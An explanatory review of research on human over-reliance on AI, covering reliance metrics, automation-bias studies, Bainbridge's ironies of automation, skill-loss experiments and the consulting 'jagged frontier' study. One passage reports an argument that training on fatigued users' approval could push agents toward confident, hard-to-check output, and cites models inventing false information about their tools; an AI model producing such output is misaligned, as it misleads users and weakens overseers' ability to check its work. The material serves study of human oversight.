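# Whether findings about human over-reliance on AI survive rapid capability gains

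## What over-reliance on AI is and how it is measured

Over-reliance on AI means accepting AI output that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites the lawyers who submitted a court brief with six case citations that a chatbot had made up. Psychologists and engineers developed the idea before chatbots, in studies of cockpits and control rooms where people monitored automatic systems that worked nearly all the time. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined the "misuse" of automation as overreliance on it, and "disuse" as the opposite failure. Many organisations keep a person in the process to catch the machine's errors, but this safeguard fails if the person accepts them.

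A driver over-relies on a navigation app when she follows a wrong direction, such as a turn onto a road that a sign marks as closed. She under-relies when she rejects a correct one, such as a detour around a real traffic jam. Appropriate reliance is following the good directions and refusing the bad ones, which she can do only if she can tell them apart. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system against contrary evidence, such as the sign, or to miss what the system fails to flag, such as a low bridge that is not in the app's maps. Researchers call the first kind of mistake a commission error and the second an omission error. Complacency is reduced checking of a system that has been working well, as when months of good directions lead the driver to stop reading road signs.

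Researchers used to treat complacency and automation bias as separate problems. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), proposed one model for both, based on attention. They found that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

All of these terms describe what people do. Trust is an attitude, and it does not always match behavior. For example, a customer may distrust a bank adviser but still follow the advice because it seems the best option available.

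### The standard experiment

Most experiments use a design from older research on how people take advice from one another. The participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. The first answer shows what the participant would have done without help. Without it, the experimenter can't distinguish someone who gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one from someone who would have been wrong anyway.

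Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned this procedure into two measures. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible outcomes. They set aside the four in which the person and the AI agree from the start, since nothing in those cases shows whom the person relied on. The other four give two ratios:

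- **Relative AI reliance** = cases in which the person starts wrong, gets right advice and switches to it ÷ all cases in which the person starts wrong and gets right advice
- **Relative self-reliance** = cases in which the person starts right, gets wrong advice and resists it ÷ all cases in which the person starts right and gets wrong advice

A person who always knew when to follow the AI's advice would score 1 on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. A shortfall from 1 in relative AI reliance measures under-reliance, and a shortfall in relative self-reliance measures over-reliance.

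Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures by asking 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict switched from a wrong answer to correct advice 29.6% of the time, so they under-relied in about 70% of the cases where they could have. They kept a correct answer against wrong advice 71.9% of the time, so they over-relied in about 28% of those cases. Another group also saw highlights on the words that had weighed most in the AI's verdict. That group switched to correct advice more often (38.9%) and resisted wrong advice about as often (69.5%).

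The AI was right on about 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers chose the sixteen test reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, because an experiment needs errors to measure how people respond to them. A participant who always followed the AI would therefore have scored 50% in the experiment, compared with about 86% on an ordinary set of reviews. The researchers didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was and gave them no feedback after two practice rounds, so participants had little basis for deciding how far to follow it.

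Keeping the two ratios separate guards against the common mistake of reading a rise in overall appropriate reliance as better judgment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice that draws on several kinds of data, and found that explanations in ordinary language raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. As the paper cautions, it found no evidence that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

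Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice may also change the behaviour under study. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that much real work doesn't include this step, and that people may stick to an answer once they have given it. They reanalysed an image-labelling experiment by Tejeda and colleagues that had tested designs with and without the step. People who had to answer first followed the AI less often, and their final answers were less accurate.

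### How studies define the terms

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour and finds three competing definitions. About ten experiments used what the reviewers call the traditional view, in which every wrong AI output that ends up as the final answer counts as over-reliance. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' measures. The remaining two took a "dominance" view, based on whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm.

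The choice of measure can greatly change the reported rate. Suppose an AI gives 100 wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. In 40 cases, the person had already made the same mistake and sticks with it. In the other 60, the person starts with the right answer but switches to the AI's wrong one 15 times. The traditional over-reliance rate is 55%, because the person ends up agreeing with 55 of the 100 wrong answers. Schemmer and colleagues' rate is 25%, or 15 of the 60 cases in which the person started out right. Cases where someone starts with a wrong answer and accepts correct advice are also classified differently. They count as appropriate reliance under the traditional view, but as "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view.

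In 20 of the review's 22 experiments, people answered before they saw the AI's advice, and 20 used lay participants or crowd workers. Seven used a simulated AI. Thirteen reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance. Nearly all the tasks had a fixed right answer that the person could accept or reject, and Raees and Papangelis found very little on generative AI, whose output often has no single right version.

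Ibrahim and colleagues explain why the usual measures work poorly for language models. A conversation has no single moment of decision, and an early suggestion may shape everything the person asks afterwards. A long answer can be right in one paragraph and wrong in the next. Career or relationship advice has no correct answer to check against. The researchers propose tracking how much of the AI's text remains in the finished work, whether people open the sources, and whether they reach their goal. Until such measures are common, most published rates will describe lay people sorting items into categories, and readers should be cautious about applying those rates to an accountant working through a spreadsheet with a chatbot.

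### Why a reliance rate is not a measure of harm

Even a perfectly measured rate of over-reliance leaves out how often the AI errs. The number of errors that get past the person depends on both:

**Accepted errors = decisions × (1 − AI accuracy) × share of wrong outputs accepted**

If an AI is right 80% of the time and a user accepts half of its errors, then in 1,000 decisions the AI makes 200 errors and the user accepts 100. If the AI is instead right 98% of the time, and the same user relaxes and accepts 90% of its errors, the AI makes 20 errors and the user accepts 18. Over-reliance, measured as the share of errors accepted, rises from 50% to 90%, while the number of accepted errors falls by 82%. Any AI above 90% accuracy would make fewer than 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, so the user would accept fewer errors than with the original AI even without checking anything.

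Total harm may still rise with the better AI if each of the 18 errors does more than about five and a half times as much harm as each of the 100 did. That could happen if people give the AI more important work, or if its errors go unnoticed for longer. Harm may also rise if people hand over more decisions. A user who hands over 6,000 decisions instead of 1,000 accepts 108 errors, though the risk in each decision is still far lower than before.

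In an early experiment on automation bias, described in Skitka's *Automation*, a final report for NASA's Ames research centre, 80 students ran a simulated flight in which they steered, watched gauges and reported their position. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. People with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, against 0.18 for people without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew the gauges contradicting the aid were always accurate. By any definition this is heavy over-reliance, and it did not come from inflated trust, because people underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average they guessed it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

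The aid's users still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for the unaided group. They gave about eleven more correct responses than the unaided group on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, and about six fewer on the twelve it got wrong. If people had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have had to fail on roughly 20 events in 100 before its overall benefit disappeared. This assumes that all events matter equally, which is more reasonable for a student simulation than for a real cockpit.

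Counting accepted errors still leaves out the mistakes caused by under-reliance. If the user of the 98% accurate AI also overrides 5% of its 980 correct outputs, and each question has only two possible answers, those overrides add 49 mistakes to the 18 accepted errors.

Schoeffer and colleagues worked out how, in general, the rate at which people follow an AI relates to the accuracy of their decisions. In their example, an AI gives ten recommendations on choices between two options, and seven are right. A person follows seven of the ten. If those are the seven right ones, the person catches all three errors and scores 100%. If the person overrides three right recommendations and follows all three wrong ones, the score is 40%. A person who cannot tell right from wrong recommendations, and so follows 70% of each kind, should expect to score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. The reliance rate is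 70% in all three cases, so it does not measure how well people tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

The gap narrows as AI improves. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, and a person who follows it 90% of the time, the final score can fall only between 80% and 100%. There is also less room for the person to add anything: someone who overrides more than 20% of that AI's recommendations is certain to end up less accurate than the AI alone, however well chosen the overrides are. (Whether people do add something is a separate question, that of complementarity, the case where a person and an AI together do better than either alone.)

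Schoeffer and colleagues also define over-reliance across a series of decisions, as following the AI more often than it is right. A person who always follows a 98% accurate AI over-relies by two percentage points on this definition, but has an over-reliance rate of 100% on the traditional count. The meaning of a claim that over-reliance is "rising" therefore depends on which measure is used.

### Error profiles and the question they raise

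How often people accept an AI's errors depends partly on how obvious the errors are. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how plainly an explanation exposed the AI's mistakes. Over-reliance averaged 0% in the condition that made the mistakes most obvious. They wanted more participants before relying on that figure, but its direction is unsurprising because people seldom agree with an answer they can see is wrong.

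Schemmer and colleagues make a related distinction between systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person could learn to recognise, and random ones, which do not. When all the errors are random, deciding case by case whether to trust the AI does not help, and the person does best by always following whichever of the two is right more often, themselves or the AI.

A system's error profile is how often it errs, on which tasks, and how its errors look to the person using it. A current language model's profile is very different from that of a gauge monitor or a review classifier. It errs less on many tasks, and its mistakes may sit inside fluent and otherwise correct prose. Ibrahim and colleagues expect over-reliance to matter more as AI improves, because more convincing output makes the remaining errors harder to detect. That is a forecast, and the arithmetic above shows that people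 can accept fewer errors even when errors are harder to detect. The question is therefore which findings about over-reliance depend on the error profile of the systems studied, and which would hold for any machine that people come to trust.

There are three competing views on whether findings about over-reliance will hold as AI improves. The first is that over-reliance will persist however good AI becomes, because people check less as a system proves reliable and the remaining errors are harder to notice. The second is that many of the findings reflect weak AI and artificial tests, and that following a much better system more often is mostly sensible. The third is that each finding applies to a particular way of working with AI. On this view, results about an advisor, which recommends an answer while the person decides, may not hold for autocomplete that proposes the next piece of the person's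 own work, an agent that carries out steps while the person watches, or a delegate that returns the finished job.

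## The view that over-reliance will persist however good AI becomes

Some researchers expect over-reliance to persist however good AI becomes, because they attribute it to the limits of human attention and to lack of practice. People who work with a dependable AI system have less reason to watch it, so they may miss the few errors it still makes. They also get fewer chances to do the work themselves, and can lose the skill or never learn it, even if the system makes no errors. On this view, improving the system doesn't solve these problems and may make both worse.

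### Bainbridge's argument from industrial automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made the case about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She wrote that designers may see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but still leave them every task that can't yet be automated. Usually that means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and she argued that automation makes people worse at both.

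Taking over from an automated system requires practised skill. An experienced operator brings a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and people develop it only by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have.

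An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks a picture of what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build up that picture. In an emergency there is no time for this, even though the fault probably requires unusual actions and therefore more skill than normal.

Monitoring fails for a different reason. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments that found even highly motivated people can't monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can detect faults instead, but someone must then notice when the alarm stops working, and people don't check equipment closely after it has worked well for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for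 it until the plant is beyond control.

Bainbridge called monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task", even for a fully alert operator. Engineers install a computer because it can make certain decisions faster than a person and take more into account. The operator therefore can't check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the engineers chose the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, that same judgement is a poor test of the computer.

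She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen.

The paper bases its argument on existing studies and contains no measurements of how many failures operators miss as systems become more reliable. The half-hour limit on attention may matter mainly to people who supervise an AI agent through a long run, because reading a chatbot's answer is not much like watching a still dial. The points about lost practice and about checking a superior decision-maker apply more directly to modern AI, because they depend only on the machine doing the work well.

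Both points also assume that a person still has to step in, which Bainbridge accepted isn't always true. She recommended that a plant shut itself down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap, and she thought only a reliable automatic response would work when a failure unfolds within seconds.

### Complacency as a way of spending attention

Unlike the operator in a quiet control room, who has too little to do, the people in Parasuraman and Manzey's model, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, have too much to do. Whenever they look at the automated task, they have to look away from something else. A nurse who is preparing medicines will glance less often at a patient monitor that has given no false readings for a month, and will look at the medicines instead.

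Over-reliance can be a reasonable way to save time. Suppose that checking an AI's answer takes one minute and always reveals an error, and that repairing a missed error takes 30 minutes. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, each check saves an average of six minutes of repairs. If it is wrong 2% of the time, each check saves an average of only 36 seconds, less than the minute it takes. A sensible person would then stop checking and accept every remaining error, so her over-reliance rate would be 100%.

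The model therefore supports the prediction that people will check less as AI improves, which can be tested by experiments that vary a system's reliability. It gives less support to the idea that this is harmful. In Skitka's flight simulation, people with the automated aid missed most of the events it failed to announce, but still did better overall than people without it. The harm comes when people misjudge how serious an error would be. If a missed error took ten hours to repair, checking the 98% accurate AI would save 12 minutes on average, and skipping the check would be a bad decision. Someone who is used to not checking work where errors are easy to fix may not notice when she has moved on to work where they are hard to fix.

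### How current researchers apply the argument to AI

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent must pursue her own goal while also following the agent's plan, approving its actions and foreseeing their consequences, and the agent produces text faster than she can read it. People cope by taking shortcuts. Software developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code that passes its tests is correct. Frequent requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading what they approve. Because the agent does more of the work, its user also gets less of the practice that would help her judge it.

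Mitchell and colleagues also suggest a possible way for AI development itself to increase over-reliance. Developers commonly train AI on human feedback, and often judge deployed agents by whether users approve of their work. A tired user may approve whatever is confident and easy to skim. If developers count that approval as success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careful review even harder. The AI would then improve by its developers' measure while becoming harder to oversee.

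Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but say that people seldom study explanations in detail and that no interface can prevent the fatigue of a long session. A third is that well-aligned AI won't need oversight. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that any system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail.

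These replies vary in strength. The point about fatigue does not depend on how good the AI is. But to show that progress makes oversight harder, the paper cites a finding that improving models' reasoning made them invent more false information about the tools they were using. That finding concerns particular models, and later ones may not make the same errors, so an argument that over-reliance will persist however good AI becomes can't rest on it.

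Much of the paper's evidence also comes from people who used AI to do a task, so it can't show much about how reviewing an AI's work affects the reviewer. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, notes that delegating work can reduce people's practice in doing it while letting them get better at supervising. Only studies of people supervising agents can show which effect is larger.

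Ibrahim and colleagues looked for signs of over-reliance outside the laboratory, using 1,339 reports of harm involving AI from the AI Incident Database. They gave each incident's title and description to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and counted it as over-reliance only if all three models labelled it that way. This left 147 incidents, or 11%. The yearly number rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and over-reliance remained a sustained share of all incidents. AI improved greatly over that decade, so a steady share is roughly what we would expect if this view were right.

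It is weak support, however, because the share of incidents due to over-reliance does not measure how often people over-rely on AI. If AI improved and every kind of incident became half as common per use, that share would stay the same. The database does not record uses of AI in which nothing went wrong. The models also used a broad definition of over-reliance that included using AI as the sole decision-maker where a human was needed, even if no one had a chance to reject its answer.

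The labels are uncertain too. One of the researchers labelled 100 of the incidents without seeing the models' labels. The researcher and the models each found over-reliance in 37 incidents, but only about 26 of these were the same. (According to the paper, half of the 100 came from incidents the models had labelled as over-reliance, which doesn't fit the figure of 37.) The sample deliberately included a larger proportion of incidents with that label than the whole database, so the models may have missed many cases in the rest of the database. If they missed cases at the same rate among all the incidents they rejected, the true total would be around 310, about twice the published count. Ibrahim and colleagues regard the labels as good enough to describe trends but not to support stronger claims.

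The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a wide review of research on general-purpose AI, is more cautious about the long run. It finds that evidence of automation bias in tasks done with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025, but that little research follows people over time. Among other dangers, it discusses the possibility that people's decision-making skills could decline until they can no longer oversee AI in critical sectors, though it calls such society-wide effects "highly speculative".

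Evidence that people over-rely on today's AI shows that the problem has persisted so far, but not that it would persist if AI became much more accurate, because today's AI still makes errors for people to accept. Evidence about skill loss doesn't have this limitation, because a person can lose a skill while using an AI that is always right.

### Skill loss without AI errors

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance from overdependence, a lasting habit of using AI in place of one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other. A student who copies only correct answers from an AI never over-relies on it, but may still fail to learn the subject.

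Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants tried 15 fraction problems, and one group had an assistant based on GPT-5 for the first 12. The researchers had given the assistant every solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and receive the correct answer. They then removed the assistant without warning and compared the two groups' performance on the last three problems. Participants could skip any problem and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign that someone had given up.

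The second experiment repeated the first with better screening of participants, and the third used reading comprehension questions. Each took about 13 to 15 minutes. The table shows the results on the final three questions, which everyone answered without AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI help | Solved by group without AI | Skipped after AI help | Skipped by group without AI |
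|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could meet that requirement by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check together removed 41 of the 163 people in the group without AI, but only six of the 191 in the group with it. The AI group therefore kept more people who were bad at fractions. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with a short test before the AI appeared. The gap in correct answers fell from 16 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. They also screened people in advance in the reading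 experiment, where the gap was 13 points.

How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of those who had it said they used it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group that never had AI. Those who had the assistant but ignored it solved 89%. People chose how to use it, so the differences may partly reflect who they were, though the groups had similar scores on the test beforehand.

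A more accurate model would not have changed these results much, since the assistant already had the right answers. This makes the experiments better evidence for the persistence view than any study of people who followed a weak AI's mistakes. But they don't show that a few minutes of AI use destroys a skill. People who copied answers practiced less than the comparison group, so some of the gap is learning they missed. Some may also be a passing loss of motivation, since working alone feels harder just after getting instant help. The researchers tested people immediately afterwards, when a temporary effect and a lasting one would look the same. Participants also didn't earn more for correct answers, whereas most people doing the task at work would.

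Other designs have produced less harm. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, gave 132 adults logic puzzles that required putting six objects in order. Participants worked alone for eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to a simulated AI, then alone again for eight minutes. The AI was always right. On request, it revealed the position of one object to one group and the positions of three to another. Participants could ask once per puzzle, and they lost a fifth of a point for asking if they then solved it.

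Wu and colleagues scored people by how many objects they placed correctly per minute. In the final phase, people who had used the low-information AI did worse than people who had never had AI, though a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time (p = 0.08). The high-information AI gave more useful help. People who used it did somewhat better while it was available and showed no detectable loss of skill in the final phase, when their average score did not differ significantly from that of the group without AI.

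The average combines opposite results for stronger and weaker participants. Among people who started with above-average skill, those given the high-information AI finished with 5.19 correct placements per minute, against 4.82 for similar people without AI. The weaker half finished with 2.63 with AI and 3.36 without. The weaker participants asked for help on 37% of puzzles, compared with 22% for the stronger ones, and asked sooner. They were also more likely to believe that they had found a strategy. Each subgroup had only about 20 people, so the pattern needs confirming, and a study this small could easily miss a moderate average loss.

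The two sets of experiments probably had different results because the AIs left people different amounts of work. The GPT-5 assistant gave far more information than either of Wu and colleagues' AIs and still did harm, but a complete solution leaves nothing to practise, whereas three positions out of six make a puzzle easier without finishing it. The charge for each request may also have discouraged people from asking too often, and ordinary chatbots don't have one.

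A school experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), which Heydari summarises, supports this explanation. Students who used an ordinary GPT-4 chat interface did better while they had it, but once it was taken away they did worse than students who had never used it. A tutoring version of the same model, with guidance that teachers had helped to shape, largely avoided this loss. Because the model was the same, the difference came from how it gave help. This counts against the strongest form of the persistence view, in which the harm follows from human nature whatever the design. It also means a more capable model won't remove the harm if people keep using it to get finished answers.

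Students and volunteers are mostly acquiring skills, but Bainbridge also worried about experts losing them. The best-known recent study of experts, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), examined specialists at several centres who had been exposed to AI in bowel examinations. The study is observational, and Liu and colleagues class it with the largely correlational evidence on deskilling. Such a study can show that doctors perform worse without AI after a period of using it, but not that AI was the cause, because patients, staffing or workload may also have changed. The evidence that AI erodes established expertise is therefore weaker than the evidence that it interferes with learning.

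Organisations could easily overlook such a decline. Heydari gives an example in which people's performance with AI falls from 90 to 85 while their performance without it falls from 80 to 70. The benefit of AI appears to grow from 10 points to 15, even though the work has got worse. A hospital or company that measured only the gap between staff performance with and without AI would conclude that its AI was becoming more valuable.

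### Where a lost skill still matters

The main reply to the evidence on skill loss is that a lost skill does harm only where someone still needs it. Few people regret that calculators have made them slower at mental arithmetic. Ibrahim and colleagues accept this example because calculators are highly reliable, replace a narrow skill and rarely lead to serious errors. They consider language models different because they aren't yet reliable across their many uses and may weaken broad abilities such as critical reasoning and writing. The difference in reliability will shrink as AI improves, but the effect on broad abilities may grow, since a more capable AI can take over more kinds of thinking.

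The second fractions experiment allows a rough comparison between the loss of skill and the gain from using AI. Suppose people solve 77% of problems if they never use AI, and 71% of those they face alone if they normally rely on it. Suppose also that an AI solves 98% and is available for 980 of every 1,000 problems. Relying on it would then produce about 206 more correct answers on those 980 problems and about one fewer on the other 20. The loss of skill would outweigh the gain only if each of the 20 mattered more than about 170 times as much as each of the rest.

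That is absurd for school exercises, but it may not be for Bainbridge's operators. A routine adjustment to a plant matters very little compared with an emergency, and automation leaves the emergencies to people. People might also lose much more skill after years of reliance than after 15 minutes. If their success rate without AI fell from 77% to 17%, the 20 remaining problems would need to matter only about 17 times as much as the others. No experiment has yet measured how far skill declines with long use of current AI, and the size of that decline could determine whether skill loss is a minor problem or a serious one.

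Better AI can also remove the need for a person to step in. A second system may take over when the first fails, or the work may stop safely until someone repairs the system, as Bainbridge recommended for plants that are easy to shut down. In such cases, people could lose the skill of stepping in without much harm. The view that over-reliance will persist is stronger where stopping is dangerous, as in an aircraft, or where the law requires a person to make the final decision.

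People may also need a skill to judge the AI's work, so losing that skill could lead to further over-reliance. This is plausible, since someone who can't solve a fraction problem will struggle to see that an AI's solution is wrong. But in separate experiments, Liu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues gave people correct AI help, then measured what they could do alone. Neither group tested whether people who had lost practice went on to accept more wrong answers. An experiment could test this by ending with a phase in which people use an AI that sometimes errs. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a workplace version, in which an employer plants known errors in an agent's output and checks whether the reviewer catches them.

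The case for protecting a skill is strongest for people who haven't acquired it yet. Liu and colleagues argue that a child needs fractions in order to learn algebra, even if a machine could solve every fraction problem she will ever meet. An experienced accountant who stops preparing accounts by hand can still draw on years of practice when an AI's figures look odd, but a trainee who has always had the AI can't. If her employer still expects her to catch the AI's mistakes, she will have to learn the work some other way.

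## The view that many findings reflect weak AI and artificial tests

Much of the evidence for over-reliance may reflect old AI systems and unusual experiments more than a lasting human weakness. On this view, people in many studies followed bad advice because researchers gave them an AI that was often wrong and no good way to find out how often. A much better AI would make fewer mistakes for them to accept, so following it most of the time would be sensible. In some experiments people also rejected good advice, which a general tendency to over-rely on machines doesn't explain.

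### Why experiments contain so many errors

An experiment on over-reliance must include AI errors, and a good AI makes few. If an AI is right 98% of the time and each participant answers 20 questions, about two-thirds of participants will never see it make a mistake. Each participant would have to answer about 500 questions to see ten mistakes. Researchers therefore use a weaker AI, invent one, or pick questions that the AI gets wrong, as Schemmer and colleagues did with their hotel reviews. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) gave participants 30 problems and an AI that was right 71% of the time in one version and 64% in another.

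The AI's error rate matters because it affects whether the same behaviour helps or hurts people's accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right 75% of the time. Participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. They therefore accepted about 61% of the AI's errors, a high rate of over-reliance, but also rejected about 28% of its correct advice. If rejecting correct advice always led to a wrong answer and rejecting wrong advice always led to a right one, they scored about 64%, compared with 75% if they had always followed the AI. With a 98% accurate AI, people who behaved the same way would reject correct advice in about 27 of every 100 trials and catch less than one error. Following the AI more often would improve their accuracy but raise their over-reliance rate.

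Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) raise a different objection in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They argue that an experiment can show biased decisions only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best choice from the information provided. Whether a decision was good depends on what the person could have known when making it, so someone who follows a usually reliable AI hasn't necessarily reasoned badly if the AI turns out to be wrong.

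A simplified version of one of their examples shows how an experiment can fail this test. Participants decide whether to book flights, and lose the same amount for booking a late flight as for turning down a punctual one. An AI predicts which flights will be late, and participants know it is right 80% of the time. They don't know how many flights are late.

- If 10 flights in 100 are late, the AI correctly flags 8 of those and wrongly flags 18 of the 90 punctual ones. A flagged flight then has only a 31% chance of being late (8 ÷ 26), so participants should book it despite the warning.
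- If 50 flights in 100 are late, the AI correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 10. A flagged flight has an 80% chance of being late, so participants should follow the warning.

Without the overall rate of late flights, nobody could tell which case applied, so the researchers couldn't fairly call either response a bias. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment. The other 29 may have accurately recorded what people did, but they can't show that people used their information badly.

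If results depend heavily on the particular test, remedies for poor reliance should also work in some studies and fail in others. In their review, Raees and Papangelis found that remedies improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. But the studies tried different remedies, which could also explain the mixed results.

### When all the advice is wrong

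Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could consult one.

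Every answer the AI could give in that experiment was wrong. The researchers wrote questions about details that people seldom write about online, collected wrong answers from a model called Step 3.5 Flash, and showed one at random to anyone who asked for help. They also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the hardest question but were often right on the other five.

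Marcoccia and colleagues gave participants wrong advice so that nobody could explain the result as sensible use of a reliable tool. But the participants didn't know the advice was wrong, and many had probably used chatbots that usually gave them good answers. Hullman and colleagues' standard is whether trusting the AI made sense given what participants knew. If the AI had been right, the same fall from 44% to 3% would have meant people were getting answers they couldn't have found alone.

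The same problem affects the results on confidence. In a later experiment, people without AI rated their confidence at an average of 30 out of 100, and people with AI at 76. A rating of 76 was far too high because the AI was nearly always wrong, but it would be about right with an AI that was right three-quarters of the time.

When accuracy earned no reward, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right across the experiments, and people with AI got 9.2%. This result is harder to dismiss, because some participants must have accepted a wrong answer to a question they could have answered correctly themselves.

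Paying for accuracy helped a little. In one experiment, some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. With this incentive, participants who had AI asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. They still declined to answer only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people with the same incentive but no AI.

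Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces people's admissions of ignorance as much as the advice in their experiments did. Their results are better evidence of how people respond to the questions a current model still gets wrong while sounding sure than of how they respond to it in ordinary use.

### The consulting experiment and GPT-4's limits

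A well-known experiment with management consultants has a similar limitation. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, first released as a working paper in 2023, reports how 758 Boston Consulting Group employees performed with and without GPT-4. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary of what AI can do. AI may handle one task well and fail at another that looks equally hard to a person.

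About half of the consultants planned the launch of a new shoe through 18 tasks that suited GPT-4. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their work much higher. The other 373 consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that seemed to contain everything they needed, but notes from interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer.

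The table shows how the consultants did on the brand case. Some of those with GPT-4 also received videos and documents on how to use it well. The graders who scored the writing didn't know which answer was correct.

| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Coherence of the writing (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 with training | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

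The researchers designed the case so that consultants would do well on it and GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone simply pasted in the materials, and they revised and retested it until it met that aim. The fall in accuracy therefore comes from a single case, chosen because one model from 2023 failed at it, and we can't infer from it how often AI misleads consultants in their ordinary work. Even on this case, most of those who used GPT-4 reached the right answer.

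That result probably no longer holds. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, and if one of them solved the case 95% of the time, consultants who copied its answer would do better than those who worked alone. The researchers note that a new model can bring any given task within AI's abilities. Their published results cover only GPT-4, so a direct test would give the same case to consultants using a current model.

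The difficulty of seeing where AI's limits lie may last longer. These consultants were working in their own field, could ignore the AI, and knew that their performance might affect their bonuses, yet they still did worse with it. The training didn't help them find the limit and may have made their performance worse, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Consultants who made the wrong recommendation also argued for it more coherently when they had AI. A newer model could cause the same problem on tasks it still fails if its wrong answers look as good as its right ones.

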